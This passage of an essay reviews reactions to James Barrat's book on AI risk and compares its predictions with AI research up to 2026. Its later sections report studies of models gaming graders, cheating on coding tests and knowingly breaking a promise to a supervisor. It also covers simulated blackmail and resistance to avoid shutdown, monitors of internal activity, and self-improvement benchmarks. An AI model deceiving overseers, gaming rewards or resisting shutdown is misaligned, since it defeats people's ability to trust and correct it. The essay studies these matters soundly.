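Berke complained that Barrat, Bostrom and Kurzweil all neglected earlier technologies whose predicted disasters never happened. People had feared that nuclear weapons would end civilisation, but cooperation, safeguards and technical limits had prevented it. This is a fair criticism of a book that gives so little space to remedies. The nuclear example is less reassuring about the danger itself, because governments cooperated partly in response to such warnings, and because nobody would be left to write the history if those efforts had failed. Berke preferred to start with problems already in view, such as what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash or how Apple's Siri should answer a suicidal user.

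Peter McCluskey, an investor who knew the circle's ideas well, made the most searching criticism of Barrat's book. He complained on the Bayesian Investor Blog that Barrat was not curious enough about why experts disagreed, and he thought the book presented Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organised but less rigorous way. Barrat dismissed his critics as muddled, but McCluskey had found that critics often ignored one step in the argument because they had already considered and rejected another.

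A made-up case shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose the argument has four steps, and a critic gives three of them a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, and the fourth a 10 per cent chance. The chance that the whole argument holds is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent.

If Barrat completely convinces the critic of one of the first three steps, the figure rises only to about 8 per cent. To change the critic's mind, Barrat has to find out which step the critic rejects, which requires the curiosity McCluskey found missing.

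McCluskey also wanted better comparisons. Barrat's examples of meetings between advanced and less advanced beings were all of Europeans arriving in the Americas. McCluskey suggested Japan's contact with the West, humans and Neanderthals, and the bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy. The outcomes of these meetings ranged from extinction to a partnership that has lasted more than a billion years.

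John (2016), in *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, accused Barrat of writing a "rhetorical tract" while pretending to explore ideas. Gareth John, a former Buddhist priest who described himself as a layman, cited a long list of pages on which Barrat speaks of disaster as almost certain. He accepted that AI carried enormous risks and objected mainly to Barrat's certainty. His review was critical even though it appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded with the sociologist James Hughes, another of Barrat's interviewees.

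John also quotes Barrat as saying that only a minority of the AGI builders he spoke to had read anything by MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Hughes's institute or Omohundro, and that many did not know a community was worried about their work. This complicates the idea of a closed circle, since the builders and the worriers attended some of the same conferences but most of the builders had not learned their views from the worriers.

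### What ordinary readers said

Forum comments and reader reviews come from people who chose to write them, so they show the kinds of reaction the book provoked but not how common each kind was.

On 7 December 2013 someone posted an article about the book to the discussion site MetaFilter. Five minutes later a commenter asked how many years AI had been "only thirty years away", and 28 people marked the comment as a favourite. Others said that a machine could not become superintelligent within hours without new hardware and people to install it. One told the alarmed writers to talk to programmers, because code is "more brittle than they know". Another had lost patience with the subject because climate change and antibiotic resistance were already here.

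The article compared people facing a superintelligence to ants. One commenter replied that people don't kill ants merely because they exist. Another asked why a more intelligent being wouldn't see that killing is wrong. This is an objection to the third of Muehlhauser's six claims, that intelligence does not make a machine benevolent. The article gave almost no argument for that claim. Many people in the thread were probably reacting to a summary of the book rather than to the book.

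Readers of the book itself were kinder. Its 3,927 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.7 stars, and 61 per cent are four or five stars. The day after publication, one reader wrote that it had changed his entire outlook on AI. In September 2013, a reader with a free advance copy concluded that the real danger lay in secret military research. In April 2015, another reader was more worried about military funding and cybercrime than about superintelligence, because people could do something about those two problems now. Others complained of repetition and fearmongering. One, who had also read an advance copy, asked what she was supposed to do, since Barrat presented every remedy as doomed to fail.

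In March 2017, a reader with an engineering background objected to Barrat's warning that a machine might use people for their atoms. The reader pointed out that all living things contain 600 to 1,000 gigatons of carbon, while the Earth's rocks contain more than 60 million, so killing people for carbon would be like killing a lion to drink its blood beside a river. People alone contain less than a tenth of a gigaton. This refutes the idea that a machine would hunt people for raw material. But Yudkowsky's line also covers a machine that digs up the rocks, farms and cities for its own use, and people could not survive that even if the machine had no use for their carbon.

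In June 2018 another reader objected to the idea of one machine suddenly taking over. He argued that the first human-level AI would arrive in a world already full of AI that was nearly as good, along with specialised programs that were better at particular tasks. His view is close to Robin Hanson's in the debate about takeoff.

### Musk, Bostrom and the evidence of influence

Several of these readers had come to the book through someone else. The engineer found the subject through Tim Urban's essay on Wait But Why, and two readers in 2018 mentioned that Elon Musk had recommended the book. On 2 August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He then added that Barrat's book was "also worth reading", as quoted by The CEO Library. Open Road, which sells the e-book, goes further, saying Musk named it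 one of five books everyone should read about the future.

Musk had other sources of information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* noted that he had invested in Vicarious, one of the seven organisations on Barrat's list. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that Tallinn had helped to found, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

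By then Barrat had become a source himself. TIME listed him among five "very smart people" who feared an AI apocalypse, according to Penguin Random House's *James Barrat*. The list also included Bostrom and Vernor Vinge, both of whom Barrat had quoted in his book, so a reader who took the five names as five separate opinions would have counted some of the same reasoning twice.

Bostrom's book probably had more effect than Barrat's. Khatchadourian noted that it was a New York Times best-seller. Bailey reviewed it for Reason a year after reviewing Barrat's. According to the magazine's summary, *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity*, he agreed that surviving the intelligence explosion was "the essential task of our age", whereas Barrat had only given him "much to think about". A commenter on LessWrong, under *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*,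 was impressed by how much awareness "one high-status academic" could raise. In 2015 MIRI also credited *Superintelligence*, and recalled that when it came out, nine months after Barrat's book, such questions "were simply not a part of mainstream discussions". MIRI's staff were not neutral, since they had helped prepare Bostrom's book for publication, but they had promoted Barrat's as well.

Barrat's advantage was that he was easier to read, as one commenter pointed out in *The AI Revolution*, an EA Forum thread about Urban's essay. Another commenter in the thread had thought superintelligence unlikely before reading the essay, and now thought it quite likely. Urban had used both Barrat's book and Bostrom's, so Barrat may have helped persuade someone who had never read his book.

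The reviews, ratings and polls do not show how much Barrat's book affected public opinion. In 2015 a Monmouth University poll found that 44 per cent of Americans were worried that AI might eventually threaten humanity's existence, and in 2016 a YouGov poll found that 36 per cent of British adults saw it as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. There is no comparable poll from before the book came out in October 2013. Bostrom's best-seller, Musk's tweets, Stephen Hawking's warnings and films such as *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina* and a new *Avengers* film about a murderous AI also came between the book and the polls, and may have influenced the results.

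Even a good poll would have missed the book's direct effect. If it had sold 50,000 copies in the United States and persuaded every buyer, it would have changed the minds of about 0.02 per cent of American adults. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, roughly 150 times as large. If Barrat changed what the public believed, he must have done it mostly through people with bigger audiences, such as Miller, Urban and Musk, each of whom also had other sources.

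## How the books' picture compares with AI as it was built

In 2013, Barrat's readers had no AI system to compare with the Busy Child. By late 2026, AI systems were writing software and doing some of the research behind their own successors, so anyone can now check a good part of what he told them. Chace's book presents much of the same picture, but Barrat's version is the most detailed.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

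In Barrat's first chapter, the machine will do almost anything to fulfil "whatever goals it's programmed to fulfill". Engineers train today's leading systems in two stages rather than programming goals into them. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains this two-stage training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

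In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. In the simplest version, the training algorithm then changes each connection *w* by

Δ*w* = *η* × (*R* − *b*) × ∂ log *p*/∂*w*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the attempt, *R* is the attempt's score, *b* is the average score and *η* sets the size of the step. Attempts that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

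The formula does not account for why an attempt scored well. Suppose the grader runs ten tests on a piece of software. An honest program passes nine, and a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers passes all ten. If the average score is nine, the algorithm leaves the honest approach as likely as before and makes the cheating one more likely, although nobody gave an instruction to cheat.

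Yudkowsky's story about the tanks was probably a legend, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two real cases like it. A game-playing program earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A program meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

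Barrat was wrong about where a machine's goals would come from. Companies write long documents about how their models should behave, but they use them to guide training, and a model can finish training without following them.

### An experiment on pleasing the grader

If graders shape a model's behaviour, the model may learn to please them. This is hard to detect because a model that does what its users want and one that does what its grader rewards will behave the same way as long as the users and the grader agree. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two cases by changing what a model believed about its grader.

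The researchers chose three matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Then they generated thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers in which OpenAI's grader favored one style and the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law favored the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never showed an AI acting on a preference, so the model had no example to imitate.

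For a style *f*, the measure is

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other party does not) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants *f* and the grader does not).

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wanted would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved the claim or suspected a test.

The researchers found that the method needed the second party to distinguish whom a model was trying to please. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes early trials that used only one party at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

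Researchers applied the finished method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model, from different points in one run of reinforcement learning. They made 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, for a total of 144. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less.

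Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then do a job it could not finish without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

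| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader about doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model from late in training wrote "This is explicit deception" and went ahead.

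The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it was trained on any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped once it had learned that the grader valued honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose behaviour they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained two models that cheated on coding tests. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2. The method worked less well on a model the team had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

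These figures come from one training run on short coding jobs, using snapshots without safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They do show that training can strengthen an aim that no one wrote down. That is closer to the worry of Itamar Arel, the engineer who expected rewards to set machines against people, than to the Busy Child. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. A model may try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and the grader in a coding task, rather than pursue one fixed goal in every plan.

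A model might seek its grader's approval only to prevent retraining that would change some other aim, which would be closer to Omohundro's theory. The experiment cannot distinguish such a model from one that seeks approval as an end in itself.

### Machines that help to build their successors

No machine has transformed itself within days as the Busy Child does. A company trains a new model over weeks or months on thousands of chips, and people decide when to start. But AI now does much of the work between one model and the next. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems.

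The people in charge take Good's scenario seriously. Kaplan writes that researchers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because they are uncertain how to make AI safe. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that much recent progress had come from better algorithms rather than more computing, and that this progress might speed up as AI did more of the research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His remarks support one part of Barrat's story, in which nearly all the Busy Child's gains come from software.

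It is harder to say how much AI has sped up the research. In November 2026 METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

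The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed one such reading in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of improvement at Anthropic rose by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI agents caused the second speedup, something else must have caused the first, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic adopted the same method a year later. On this view, each company sped up once, and neither case shows AI speeding up its own improvement.

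A direct test gives a mixed result. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 problems in AI research on which an agent tries to improve a method that already works. The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the agent covers. If the original method solves 11 per cent of problems and the agent's version solves 74 per cent, the score is

(74 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 71 per cent.

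The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 per cent, and no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pretraining. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". Agents stopped too early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, is one of the project's senior advisers.

The scores could mislead in either direction. A perfect result is often impossible, so 30 per cent may be better or worse than a good human researcher would do. Astra's predecessor had scored 24.9 only about a month earlier, so the conclusion may not last. Each attempt was limited to the work one advanced chip can do in 12 hours. At normal training speeds that is fewer than 10²⁰ operations, less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ that McCandlish used as his yardstick for Claude.

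Some ideas bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A machine trying to improve itself would have to wait for large, expensive experiments to find such designs, which the Busy Child never has to do. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies seem to measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

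Other informed people doubt that the process will run away at all. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but does not expect a fast takeoff. Belief in an intelligence explosion was nevertheless widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs by 2026, according to the introduction to a sceptic's essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), whereas the AAAI panel had been sceptical of one in 2009. Good's loop now exists, but it is slow and people are still part of it. Nobody knows whether it would go faster without them, and nothing so far supports Barrat's figure of two days.

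### Resisting shutdown

Barrat wrote that the machine would "not want to be turned off", whatever its goal. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), researchers found in 2025 that models from several companies would blackmail a user in a simulated workplace to avoid a shutdown, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown, much as Omohundro's chess robot would.

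When Gary Marcus criticised the theory in 2013, nobody could point to a machine that behaved as it predicted. Now people can, and Omohundro deserves credit for the prediction. But the experiments do not establish his explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who fight to survive and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off, so a model might be imitating them. The researchers also designed some of the test situations to provoke bad behaviour.

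The theory is also hard to refute. Omohundro predicted that advanced AI "of any design" would have these drives unless someone explicitly counteracted them, so his theory is consistent both with a model that resists shutdown and with one that has been trained not to. A better test would give otherwise identical models many different goals and see whether nearly all of them came to resist shutdown. Barrat's claim about "almost any goal" has not been tested this way.

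### Several companies with secrets

The Busy Child belongs to a single laboratory that works out of sight, and Barrat writes that the first AI able to improve itself "is already the winner". But in the same chapter he also writes that many organisations in many nations were trying to build AGI.

That forecast was more accurate. Lambert describes two or three companies as having the best models, and the lead has changed hands. On the RSI Bench tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4 per cent, about two points behind OpenAI's best. None of them is secret either, and ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in 2025.

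AI companies often keep their best work secret. In December 2026 Kaplan published charts that included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, as the Chinese site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company that can use its best model before anyone else resembles UberTool, the imaginary company in Robin Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky that keeps its best tools to itself, but UberTool had no rivals with tools nearly as good.

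McCandlish's disclosure about computing makes a hidden project easier to imagine. Several proposals for international control of AI depend on watching the largest computing centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that if better algorithms let companies train leading models with less computing than people thought, they might eventually be able to do it in a smaller, unwatched centre. Barrat's claim about the winner is still untested, because no company has built an AI that leaves the others behind.

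### How black the box is

Barrat's account of neural networks has held up better than his opening story. He thought that nobody understood what happened inside a network and that nobody could ever verify it was safe. The first claim is no longer entirely true.

Researchers can now find some things in a network that the model does not put into words. Højmark and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. They also found an internal representation of the grader, and when they suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

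The second half of Barrat's claim still holds, because nobody can inspect a large network and certify that it is safe. Researchers who find the representation they were looking for still do not know what else the network contains. Kaplan's article is a response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies stop at agreed limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such limits would be unnecessary if anyone could verify that the models were safe.

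### Hinton, Bengio and the case for the circle

One defence of Barrat is that few people had studied superintelligence risk. Stuart Russell, who was at the centre of the field, recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI researchers had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines but had given "little or no consideration" to what would happen if they succeeded. He and Peter Norvig ended their 1995 textbook with a section on that question, but it reached no firm conclusion. A journalist who wanted a worked-out answer in 2011 had to go to people like Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom.

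The defence became stronger in 2023, when two of the chief inventors of deep learning warned publicly about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May. He had assumed for years that networks would improve as they became more like brains, but large language models led him to think that they might already have a better way to learn. A thousand copies of a network can each train on different material and then combine the changes to their connections, so each copy gains what all the others have learned. People have to explain things to one another, which is far slower. He concluded that machines might overtake people much sooner than he had expected.

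Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems. In May he and Hinton signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

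Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio knew far more about neural networks than anyone Barrat is known to have relied on, and both were casting doubt on their own life's work. They came to agree with the circle in California and Oxford about the danger as they saw what their machines could do, which suggests that the alarm was not merely a product of friendships within that circle. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, stayed calm and said so publicly.

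Their support is limited as evidence because it came ten years too late to justify Barrat's choice of interviewees and was not entirely independent of the circle. Hinton had discussed the subject with Bostrom by 2015, and he already thought then that people would struggle to control a more intelligent machine. In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of when such a machine would arrive.

### One theory or the nature of AI

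The strongest criticism of Barrat's sources is that their theories covered only one kind of machine, or only what is possible in principle. Omohundro described a machine that pursues one goal consistently and protects it from change. Bostrom added, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Barrat presented the result as a discovery about AI in general, so his readers had little way to know that other designs might fail in other ways, or that a machine might have no single goal to protect.

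Clara Collier makes a related complaint in *More Was Possible* (2025), her Asterisk review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. Collier, who is worried about superintelligence herself, objects that the technology changed completely between 2008 and 2025 while the conclusion stayed the same.

Collier's best example is the book's claim that people grow AI systems rather than craft them. Yudkowsky and Soares use this as evidence that the systems will have strange aims that nobody chose. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand and thought a machine's values would change suddenly during a rapid takeoff. If that sudden change is the real reason to expect strange aims, it makes no difference how people build the early systems. Collier adds that today's models learn from human writing,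 and that when they have behaved badly, their motives have been quite easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people, for instance, because flattery keeps people using the product.

She also thinks the argument depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get it right. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, said he does not believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

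Yudkowsky's reply has some force. Even if progress is gradual, there must be a first system that could defeat everyone, and nobody can safely test in advance what it would do with that power. But gradual progress could leave people better prepared. If the last harmless system is almost the same as the first dangerous one, lessons from one will probably apply to the other. To be nearly certain of failure, Yudkowsky needs some reason to think that they won't. One such reason would be that a machine hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, which could happen without a takeoff within days.

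The circle's record since 2008 is mixed. Collier points out that Yudkowsky expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's, and it has spent years there. But Yudkowsky also objected to Bill Hibbard's plan to train machines on human smiles because a machine might learn to produce the signal instead of what people wanted, and a real model showed a similar fault in the o3 experiment. The circle therefore already had an explanation based on training, but Barrat built his opening chapter on the other explanation. He might have corrected this by interviewing a wider range of people, or by reading the same people's work differently.

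### An argument older than the circle

On a third view, it hardly matters whom Barrat interviewed, because the central worry predates them all. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had written in Science about machines that people cannot stop once they have started them. He warned that people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, at draughts. Wiener thought it was enough for concern that machines act faster than people can understand what they are doing, even if the machines are not a thousand times more intelligent than people and cannot rewrite themselves.

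Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's. His answer deserves respect because he had built one of the first programs that learned. But he treats goals as something that programmers write, as Barrat does in his first chapter. The late snapshot of o3 is a counterexample, because OpenAI's programmers did not intend it to break promises when it predicted that a grader would approve.

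The third view is right that the circle did not invent the danger. Age does not make an argument correct, though, and the earlier writers did not agree with one another about how things would go wrong:

| Source | Why people might lose control | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | The machine's purpose differs from what people want, and it acts too fast for them | Checking the purpose before starting |
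| Good, 1998 | Rival countries cannot stop building the machines | Agreement between the rivals |
| Omohundro, 2008 | The machine protects its goal and gathers resources | Careful design of the goal |
| Hinton, 2023 | Networks pool what they learn and overtake people | Research on control before that happens |
| Højmark and colleagues, 2026 | Training teaches a model to please its grader | Checks throughout training |

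Some of these explanations overlap. Hinton also said in 2023 that a machine able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find it useful to gain control, which is close to Omohundro's argument. But the remedies differ. Even a perfect statement of the machine's goal would not help much if training produced a different goal or a rival country ignored the statement. Hinton's and Bengio's alarm is therefore good evidence for Barrat's warning that people could lose control of AI, but much weaker evidence for his account of how it would happen.
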